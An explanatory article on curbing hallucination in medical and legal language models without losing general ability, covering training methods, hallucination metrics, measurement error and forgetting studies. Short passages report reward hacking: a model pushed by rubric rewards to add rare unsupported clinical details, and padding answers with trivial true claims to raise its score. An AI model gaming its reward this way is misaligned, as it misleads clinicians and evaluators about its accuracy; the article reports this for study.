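# Hallucination control in specialised language models and its effect on general ability

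## How specialised language models are made

Developers usually make a specialised language model by further training a general-purpose model for one field, such as medicine or law. This starting model, called the base model, already has broad knowledge and skills. Much of this work aims to reduce hallucination, in which a model presents as fact a statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support.

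Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records rulings where a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, typically fake citations. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By late November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, although the quarterly numbers had fallen from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter. In the landmark case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers had used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, so the count reflects hallucination in general and is little evidence about specialised models.

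A hospital group's doctors might ask an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) about drug doses. If the model sometimes invents doses, the group will want to stop this without damaging the model's other abilities, because a model that learned the correct dose per kilogram but could no longer multiply would be no safer than the old one. To answer "How much paracetamol for a child of 18 kg? One line, in milligrams", for example, the model must know the dose (15 mg per kilogram of body weight), multiply it by the child's weight to get 270 mg, and give the answer in the requested format.

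The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which introduces Google's open medical models, gives practical reasons for adapting an open model. An institution can run the model on its own machines, freeze and document one version, keep costs down and control all further training. Raw accuracy is a poor reason for choosing this approach. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 69.1% for the newer MedGemma with 4 billion weights and 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's large general model.

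### Pretraining and knowledge in the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the function computes.

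Pretraining sets a model's weights. Developers feed the model a passage from a large body of text, take the probability p that it gave to the actual next token, and compute a loss, −log p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows steeply as p approaches 0. They then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat this over trillions of tokens.

The model learns a drug's dose only by being trained to predict text that states it. It stores the paracetamol dose as a tendency of its weights to give "15" a high probability in the right context, rather than as an entry in a table. This is what "knowledge held in the weights" means. If the text barely mentioned a drug, the model still produces a number just as fluently. The hospital also can't repair the model's pharmacology in isolation, because the same weights produce doses, arithmetic and grammar, and training that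 changes them to improve one can disturb the others.

### Continued pretraining

The most direct way to put more pharmacology into the weights is continued pretraining, in which developers keep the next-token loss but switch the training text to textbooks, guidelines and drug references. *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach in medicine, where continued pretraining adds knowledge and later training on instructions teaches the model to use it in response to requests.

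*Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes this step for a Chinese medical model with 32 billion weights. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model from Alibaba. They gathered medical textbooks, drug knowledge bases, recent clinical guidelines and de-identified patient records, then rewrote the text for clarity under a rule restricting statements that the source neither contained nor implied. They also inserted short passages of worked reasoning, called "thinking notes", next to important conclusions.

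The mixture was two fifths medical text, two fifths general text and one fifth mathematical reasoning. The team included the general text and mathematics to keep the model's other abilities from decaying. Google's developers were more cautious with the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. They returned to the original training mixture of Gemma 3, their general model, and gave the new medical material, at this stage images with accompanying text, a weight of 10%. The hospital would also have to choose its proportions. With more pharmacology in each batch, its model should learn doses faster but get less practice at everything else.

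### Supervised fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, a model is good at continuing guidelines, but it may well respond to a doctor's question with more questions, because that is how a list of questions continues. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer instead. Developers collect example requests with the answers they want and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, normally computed only on the answer tokens. The hospital's examples might pair questions about doses with one-line replies in milligrams.

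The Baichuan-M2 team used 2 million such examples, about 20% of them medical. Many of the rest covered general instructions and reasoning, so this stage also served both purposes.

SFT can also teach a model the specialist knowledge itself. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn about 5.25 million medical documents into question-answer pairs and added 142,000 real medical questions answered by GPT-4. They trained Baichuan2, a general model, on all of this data in a single run, with the document-based pairs weighted towards the beginning. They argued that training in two separate stages changes the kind of data twice, and that each change risks forgetting, where a model fails on items it used to get right. The larger version of the resulting model, HuatuoGPT-II, averaged 52.3 across the two tracks of the 2023 Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, against 43.0 for the general chat version of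 Baichuan2 of the same size. However, the method makes the training data depend on another model's accuracy, and Chen and colleagues had to add automatic checks to keep the generated answers close to their source documents.

### Preference optimisation

SFT uses only answers that developers want the model to imitate, while preference optimisation also uses answers they want it to avoid. The hospital's pharmacists would read two replies to the same question and mark the better one, and training would then make similar replies more likely.

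The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the stage began, the reference model. Write π(a) for the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer a, π₀(a) for the probability under the reference model, and b for the rejected answer. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β · ( log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ) )

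where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to where both started. The constant β governs how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names MedFound as a medical model whose developers used DPO to bring its answers into line with expert preferences.

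This training probably teaches the model little new pharmacology. Mostly it makes some of the answers the model could already have given more likely, and which ones depends on what the pharmacists checked. If they judged tone and thoroughness but didn't check the arithmetic, the model becomes more likely to give a wrong dose in a polite, thorough answer.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

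Reinforcement learning does not require example answers written in advance. Developers supply questions, the model generates answers, and a reward function scores them. In the Baichuan-M2 team's variant, the model generates a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the average is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.8 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.3 becomes less probable. The reward may be based on a simple match with a known answer or on a verifier, which is a model or pipeline that checks the output. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) describes how the model's developers built a set of medical problems with checkable solutions, along with a verifier. They first trained the model to reason at length and then applied reinforcement learning.

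A reward covers only what somebody thought to score. Everything else can drift. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability that the new model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the reference model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that after "18 × 15 =" the reference model gives 0.9 to "270" and 0.1 to a single wrong answer. If the new model gives the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Small shifts cost little and large ones a good deal. The training then maximises

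average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

A large β penalises the model heavily for departing from the reference model, so it changes little and keeps its arithmetic ability, but it also continues to invent doses. With β near zero, the penalty is too weak to preserve the model's abilities.

The effect of the KL penalty therefore depends on which text developers apply it to. During continued pretraining, the Baichuan-M2 team used the general model as the reference and applied the penalty only to general and mathematical text, leaving the model free to change on medical text. This seems sensible for the hospital, which needs the model to learn new doses without losing its ability to multiply. The team removed the penalty in the reinforcement learning stage because it slowed the growth of the reward and required them to run a second model alongside the first. By contrast, *Baichuan-M3*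 (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a final training stage that combines task rewards with a KL penalty. This stage replaces the single reference model with several teacher models, including one that the team had trained for instruction-following and general reasoning.

### Retrieval

The hospital could also use retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Search software finds the relevant page of the hospital's drug reference and adds it to the prompt, and the model uses that page to generate its answer. When a recommended dose changes, a pharmacist edits the document and the model needs no retraining. The base model's general ability stays the same, at least for questions that bring in no retrieved text. A general model with retrieval is not, strictly speaking, a specialised model, because its weights haven't changed, but developers can combine retrieval with specialised training.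 Baichuan-M2's SFT data, for example, included examples of answering from retrieved medical documents.

Legal research services such as Lexis+ AI use retrieval, but they still hallucinate in 17% to 33% of answers, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Two demands and two measurements

Whichever methods it combines, the hospital wants the new model to hallucinate less about drugs and to have high retention. Retention is the degree to which the new model keeps the general ability of its base model. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since the unmodified base model has perfect retention, and a model that answers "I don't know" to every question about doses never invents a dose.

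The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives the percentage of correct answers on both medical and general tests for two sizes of model.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B (base) | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B (base) | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 50.7 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 43.6 | 39.1 | 67.5 | 60.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (many subjects and languages) | 54.5 | 55.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |

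The top row shows a clear success, but on MMLU Pro the smaller model lost 4.5 points and the larger one 7.3. Google's developers call these decreases minor, which seems to understate the larger model's loss. The test has 12,032 questions, so chance accounts for well under a point or two. Differences in test conditions may account for more, because the developers took the Gemma 3 figures for the two general tests from earlier publications. Scores on Global MMLU Lite hardly changed, so a developer who checked general ability with that test alone would have found no problem.

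The medical row also needs some caution. The larger MedGemma scored 87.7 with test-time scaling (extra computation while answering), and the Gemma 3 figure has no such label in the report. More importantly for the hospital, MedQA measures exam accuracy rather than how often a model hallucinates. The model chooses among four given options and never has to supply a dose itself.

The choice of comparison model can also mislead. The Baichuan-M2 team support their claim of preserved general ability with a table in which their model matches or slightly beats Qwen3-32B, for example by 86.0 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. But they built Baichuan-M2 from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, so the table shows that it is a capable general model for its size, not whether medical training weakened its general ability. Comparing its instruction-following with that of Qwen2.5-32B-Base would also be awkward,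 because the base model had not yet had instruction training. A cleaner test would put the same base model through the same stages without the medical data.

Even within its own field, a specialised model's score can rise while its answers become less reliable. Baichuan-M2 was rewarded mainly according to rubrics, which list the points a good medical answer should cover. The Baichuan-M3 team report that once the model covered the common points, further training pushed it to add rarer clinical details for small gains in score, which raised the risk of hallucination. The team then added a second verifier, which checks individual claims against medical sources.

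## What counts as a hallucination and how it is counted

A statement can be a hallucination because it is false or because the available evidence doesn't support it. The first test compares the statement with the world, and the second compares it with the material the user supplied. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the common terms "factuality hallucination" for a statement that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for one that departs from the prompt.

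A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators checked the model's statements against. One option is to check them against known facts. If the hospital's model gives a child's dose of paracetamol as 50 mg per kilogram, any drug reference will show that this is false. Another is to check them against a source document. If a doctor pastes in a clinic letter that gives the child's weight as 18 kg and the model's summary says 16 kg, the summary contradicts the letter, but it could still be true because the clinic may have mistyped the weight. A statement can pass either check and fail the other.

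*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a statement as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual correctness separately. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is true.

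Bang and colleagues don't count outdated truths as hallucinations because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas an outdated model needs newer information. This is a good reason to label outdated truths separately, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the count, because an old dose stated as current can harm a child whatever the source of the error. The narrower definition is also hard to apply, since outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that developers of most advanced models trained on it.

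Omissions need to be counted separately from false statements. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the daily maximum may be dangerous, even though it contains no false statements.

Reasoning errors are harder to classify. If the model writes that 15 mg per kilogram for an 18 kg child comes to 280 mg, it has the right facts but has multiplied incorrectly. The result is still a false statement about a dose, so a checker that looks only at the result will record a hallucination. A developer might then assume the model lacks pharmacology knowledge and add more drug texts to the training data, when the model has actually become worse at arithmetic. A specialised model's loss of general ability can therefore be counted as hallucination within its field.

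### Hard cases

Whether added content counts as a hallucination depends on the task and the expected scope of the output, as *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Suppose nobody mentions allergies during a consultation, but the model's clinical note says "no known drug allergies". Even if the patient has none, the statement counts as a hallucination because the next doctor would infer from it that somebody asked. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, similarly counts clinical information as a hallucination if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. A record of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes entails that the patient has diabetes, so a summary may add that. The same rule would be absurd for an open question about drug doses, where the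 user wants facts that the prompt lacks.

A legal brief can cite a real source for a point the source does not support. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a 2025 brief in which a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must show. The decision exists and the reference leads to it, but the court did not address that point. A checker that splits the sentence into "*Blackwell v. Eskin* is a Pennsylvania decision" and "a plaintiff must show the precise words" might find both true and miss the false claim that *Blackwell* supports the rule.

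Researchers have begun to test that link directly. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses recent decisions of New York's highest court to build a benchmark for checking individual claims against a specific source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) assumes the cited authority is real and tests whether the cited page supports the claim. Models in that study tended to accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

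A correct dose for the wrong patient raises a similar problem. A dose of 270 mg of paracetamol is right for a child of 18 kg, but a child of 12 kg should get 180 mg. The statement "270 mg is a suitable dose for a child" is therefore true of many children but not of the 12 kg child. HealthBench-Hallu, the medical metric that *Baichuan-M3* introduces, explicitly counts correct knowledge applied in the wrong context as a hallucination. But its method also requires each claim to make sense outside the original conversation, so the error can be detected only if the software that extracts the claim includes the child's weight with the dose.

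### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead scores atomic claims, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. Single sentences are also too large a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

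Take the answer "Paracetamol relieves pain and fever. Give a child 15 mg per kilogram every two hours." The checker proceeds in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims: paracetamol relieves pain, it relieves fever, a child's single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and the interval between doses is two hours.
2. It searches a trusted source for evidence on each claim.
3. It labels each claim. The source supports the first three, but it gives a minimum interval of four hours, so the last claim is false.
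4. It aggregates the labels. Three of four claims have support, so the hallucination rate is 25% of claims.

For an answer y, Min and colleagues define

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

and FActScore is the average of f over all the answers a model gives, excluding prompts where it abstains. They tried it on biographies of 183 people, with English Wikipedia as the source. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and a separate group labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searched the web. These were general systems of 2023, long since superseded. One pattern from the study bears on specialised fields, though: ChatGPT's score fell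 from about 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the rarest.

The method assumes that every claim can be checked against the source without dispute, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions reasonably well. Medicine meets them less well, since national guidelines can conflict on the same drug and a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong approval date.

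HealthBench-Hallu applies the method to answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing models. GPT-5 extracts the claims, replaces pronouns with names and removes duplicates. In multiple-choice questions it also leaves out the wrong options that the model merely repeats, which would otherwise look like false claims. A second model then searches authoritative medical sources, several times if necessary, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The weighted hallucination rate is

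H = (1 × refuted + 0.5 × uncertain + 0 × supported) / all claims

An answer with 40 claims, of which 2 are refuted and 3 uncertain, gets (2 + 1.5) / 40 = 8.75%.

The half weight for uncertain claims is a convention. An uncertain claim may be a fabrication, or it may be correct but poorly documented, as facts about rare diseases often are. An evaluator who counts only demonstrated falsehoods would report 5% for the same answer, and one who counts every unsupported claim would report 12.5%. The choice can also change a ranking. Baichuan-M3 scores 3.5% with these weights and GPT-5.2 about 3.8%, but counting only refuted claims would put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead, at 2.37% against 2.45%.

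### The denominator

If an answer about a drug contains 20 claims and 4 are false, its hallucination rate is 20%. Adding 20 trivial true claims, such as "paracetamol is a medicine" and "a doctor can advise on doses", lowers the rate to 10%, although the 4 false claims remain and the reader has more text in which to overlook them. The Baichuan-M3 team identify this as a way for a model to get a higher training reward without becoming more accurate.

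*Core* (2024) addresses such padding by selecting only claims that are informative and do not repeat one another. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) objects to weighting claims equally and proposes metrics that account for each claim's importance. Both make the score harder to inflate, but a person or model must decide which claims are informative or important.

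A simpler precaution is to publish the counts along with the rate. In the padded example, the number of false claims per answer stays at 4. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and how often the model abstains, because a model can raise its FActScore by writing less or answering less often. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37, so GPT-4 gave readers more correct facts and more false ones.

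The hallucination rate also depends on how answers are combined. If one answer has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has 1 out of 38, the average of the two rates is 26.3%. Pooling the claims gives 2 out of 40, or 5%.

The rate per answer can be much higher than the rate per claim. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim. The figure of 17% to 33% for Lexis+ AI and similar legal services is a rate per answer, so their rate per claim could be much lower.

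Even a single paper may use the same name for different rates. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination rate" for both long and short answers. For long answers, it is the number of incorrect claims divided by the number of extracted claims. For short answers, it is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions, including those where the model replied "I don't know".

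### Doctors' labels on clinical notes

Human experts can avoid some of these problems, but checking by hand takes a lot of work. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports what it describes as the largest manual evaluation of clinical notes generated by language models. The notes came from GPT-4, a general model not specialised for medicine. In each of 18 experiments, the team varied the prompt or the workflow and produced notes for 25 consultations, mostly from a public set of mock primary care appointments, which gave 450 pairs of transcripts and notes.

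The team recruited 50 doctors. Two of them reviewed each note sentence by sentence and marked any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

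| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Each note had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, a ratio of about nine omissions to one hallucination. The two rates make omissions look only a little more than twice as common because they have different denominators, and transcripts are much longer than notes. As Asgari and colleagues stress, a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

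Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, where the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact. In the rest, the note mixed up unrelated topics or gave an invented cause for a condition. The team graded major errors a second time, using a method adapted from the rules for medical devices. This second grade combines how likely the error is with how much harm it could do, from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients.

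The 1.47% rate combines experiments that produced notes in different ways. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note, and this version produced 54 hallucinations, over a quarter of the total. Other prompts produced only three or four in 25 notes. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were improving.

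*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates across studies. Differences in tasks, definitions and denominators probably explain much of this range, so the lowest rate does not show which model is best.

### Citations in legal documents

Legal citations offer a more convenient unit, because an evaluator can look each one up. Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts for drafting legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. "*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348", for example, fails because that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

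The rate was around 25% of citations for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but it rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of false ones per document can grow even when the rate does not. All eight models are general-purpose. The rates are lower bounds because the count leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point, so a brief whose only errors were like the one about *Blackwell* would score 0%.

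### Measurement error

Each step of an automatic check can distort the result, starting with how the text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the same text's FActScore changes with the splitting method.

In *Baichuan-M3*, GPT-5 was too slow to extract claims during training, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model recovered 72.8% of the claims GPT-5 extracted, and 45.6% of the claims it produced were absent from GPT-5's list. These extra claims are not necessarily mistakes, because the comparison measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with a list drawn up by doctors.

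Missed claims can raise or lower a hallucination rate, depending on how many of them are false. Suppose GPT-5 finds 40 claims, 4 of them false, which gives a rate of 10%. If the smaller extractor recovers 29 of those claims, the rate among them could range from 0%, if it misses all 4 false claims, to 13.8%, if it finds all 4. Any additional claims the smaller extractor finds could also raise or lower its rate.

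The published HealthBench-Hallu rates come from GPT-5's lists, so the 27.2% loss does not affect them directly. But the training reward came from the smaller extractor, which means the team trained the model on one measure and tested it on another. Two competent extractors can disagree about over a quarter of the claims in the same answers. A rate of 3.5% from one pipeline and 5% from another is therefore poor evidence that the first model is more accurate. Comparisons within one pipeline are safer, though a model's writing style may still affect what the extractor finds.

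The choice of evidence can matter even more. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models and looked up the statutes they cited in a database built from court decisions. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later it held 331 million records, and the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed, though the differences between them were not statistically reliable with either version. All 54 citations flagged using the smaller database were real provisions. Of the four flagged using the larger one, two cited provisions numbered beyond the end of the relevant legal code, one was real but absent from the collected decisions, and Ovcharov could not tell whether the last was invented or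 repealed.

Labelling adds its own errors. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version comes within 2 percentage points of the human FActScore, but this is the error in the overall score, where wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. The 2-point figure also depends on choosing the best checker for each system. One checker that combined ChatGPT with retrieval gave ChatGPT a score of 65.1%, when the human figure was 58.3%, mainly because it labelled unsupported claims as supported.

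In checking legal citations, false alarms are a larger problem than missed errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55.0%. If the 84.4% and the F1 score were both calculated across all the citations together, only about 41% of its alarms were correct.

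A checker's false alarms distort the measured hallucination rate most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false claims but also flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 18 false ones and 49 true ones, giving a measured hallucination rate of 6.7%. Halving the number of false claims would lower the measured rate only to about 5.9%.

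Evaluators can correct for this if doctors label a sample of claims and thereby measure the checker's own errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But the correction needs a large sample. If the checker's false-alarm rate is really 6% instead of 5%, the same reported figure means that only 0.8% of the model's claims are false.

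## What counts as retained ability and how its loss is measured

To find out whether its specialised model can still multiply, the hospital would give that model and the base model the same general tests and compare the scores. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measure retention as

Δ = average accuracy on general tests after training − average accuracy before

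If the base model averages 70% and the specialised model 66%, Δ is −4 percentage points. Δ doesn't show why the average fell, or whether larger losses on some tasks were partly offset by gains on others.

### What a lower score can mean

Suppose the base model answered "270" to "What is 18 × 15? Give only the number", but the specialised model scores zero on the same question. The most serious explanation is that training erased the ability, so no prompt can produce the right answer. Alternatively, the ability may remain in the weights, but this prompt no longer elicits it. The model might then still produce 270 after seeing two worked examples, or while working through a question about doses.

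The model may also multiply correctly but use the wrong format. Software that looks for a bare number marks "270 mg every six hours" wrong. Training may also have changed how readily the model answers. "Please ask a pharmacist" scores zero, the same as a miscalculated answer, although only the miscalculation could lead to a wrong dose.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran into the format problem in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. When they put questions to code-specialised models in chat form, the models often replied with code that contained the answer, which made forgetting look severe. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples in the expected format. Other code models, when the answer options were numbers, gave the number instead of the letter the test required.

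Evaluators can separate these causes by reading the wrong answers, varying the prompt and, if they suspect reluctance, requiring a best guess. Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a model that fails on every prompt tried might still succeed on another.

### Losses that an average hides

Take a general test of 1,000 questions on which the base model and the specialised model both get 700 right.

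| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, so Δ is zero, yet the model now fails 80 questions it used to get right. If the losses are multiplications and the gains are capital cities, the hospital has a worse model for its purpose and a test result that shows no change. Harmon and colleagues argue that items of knowledge are not interchangeable, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two models question by question:

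F = questions right before and wrong after / all questions

Here F is 80/1,000, or 8%. Some of those 80 may be lucky guesses that later turned out unlucky, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of luck. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, a guesser is wrong three times for every time it is right, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones. In general, for an accuracy a, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The expected share of losses due to chance is then

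F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after) = 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

That leaves 5%, or 50 questions. Excluding 100 lucky guesses, about 600 of the model's 700 correct answers at the start reflected knowledge, so it has lost 50 of 600, or 8.3% of that knowledge.

The correction probably removes too little. In this example the model guesses at 400 questions and gets 100 right. If training changed nothing and the model guessed again, 75 of those 100 correct guesses would turn wrong. The formula removes only 30, because it applies the error rate for the whole test (30%) to questions where a guesser's error rate is 75%. Real models often repeat the same guess, so fewer than 75 would turn wrong in practice. Running the base model twice and counting the answers that change would be a more direct check.

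Harmon and colleagues' data include something close to that check. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, seems to have changed very little in its last round of training, yet its corrected forgetting was still 1.3% of questions. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight.

### Models specialised in code and mathematics

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks. For continued pretraining, they compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math with the general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The last row below shows the forgotten share divided by the known share.

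| | Coder 3B | Coder 7B | Coder 14B | Coder 32B | Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before (% of questions) | 50.9 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 60.4 |
| Gained (% of questions) | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Forgotten (% of questions) | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Forgotten (% of what the model knew) | 13.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 21.4 |

The 7-billion-weight Coder lost the ability to answer 7.6% of questions correctly and gained it for 6.2%, so a comparison of averages would have shown a drop of only one or two percentage points. The mathematics model lost far more, especially in subjects far from its own. It had previously answered 74.2% of liberal arts questions correctly, but it then got 20.0% of all the questions in that field wrong after having answered them correctly before. Even in mathematics, it lost 7.5% of the questions and gained 4.3%.

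Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget somewhat less. The figures for the Coder models barely support this when forgetting is measured as a share of all questions, since it rises from 3 to 14 billion weights and falls only at 32 billion. As a share of what each model knew, forgetting falls steadily with size. But smaller models also guess more, and the correction for chance does not remove all the lucky guesses. If every guess were independent of earlier ones, the remaining lucky guesses alone would come to roughly 9% of known items for the smallest Coder model and 5% for the largest, so the advantage of size could be mostly an artefact of guessing.

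### Large losses in published models

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report much heavier losses after SFT, with general scores falling by 33.2 points on average. They compared 19 models before and after fine-tuning. Sixteen were popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, eight specialised in mathematics and eight in coding. The team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a described meal.

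That average gives equal weight to 11 measures, and the two for the nutrition models each fell by about 76 points. Without those two, the average fall is 23.7 points, which is still large. Much of the loss is in following rules about the form of an answer. MathIF is a test made up of mathematics problems with formatting rules attached, such as writing only in lowercase. The mathematics models' share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but their score for obeying the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One model found the right remainder of a polynomial division but broke the lowercase rule by writing a capital R.

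The same models dropped from 90.6% to 50.2% on MGSM, a set of primary-school maths problems in several languages. Their score on a competition for the strongest school mathematicians had risen from 11.3% to 56.0%, so they are unlikely to have forgotten simple arithmetic. The MGSM measure is called "answer-prefix accuracy", and the models may well have lost marks for not introducing the answer in the requested way.

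Fine-tuning made the nutrition models more likely to answer when the input wasn't a meal. Given "Hello, world!", one fine-tuned model returned a figure for carbohydrates. The original models correctly identified non-food inputs 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned models. This is one of the few results in which forgetting directly causes hallucination. A dose model trained only on answerable questions might invent a dose for a drug that doesn't exist.

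These results are good evidence of how much general ability people lose when they download a specialised model. They are weaker evidence of how much loss SFT makes unavoidable, because developers aiming for a high mathematics score may not have checked any other ability when they chose their training settings.

### Smaller training steps

One of those settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, suspected that earlier studies had found severe forgetting partly because those studies used too high a learning rate.

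The team's main medical test used MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem consists of a short patient note and a result to calculate from it, such as a stroke-risk score. The training problems include worked solutions. The team trained three general models of 3 to 4 billion weights for 20 passes through the training data. From each run they kept the version with the best medical score, as a developer focused on medicine would. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction-following, school mathematics and Python coding. They left out coding for Gemma 3, which was weak at it before this training.

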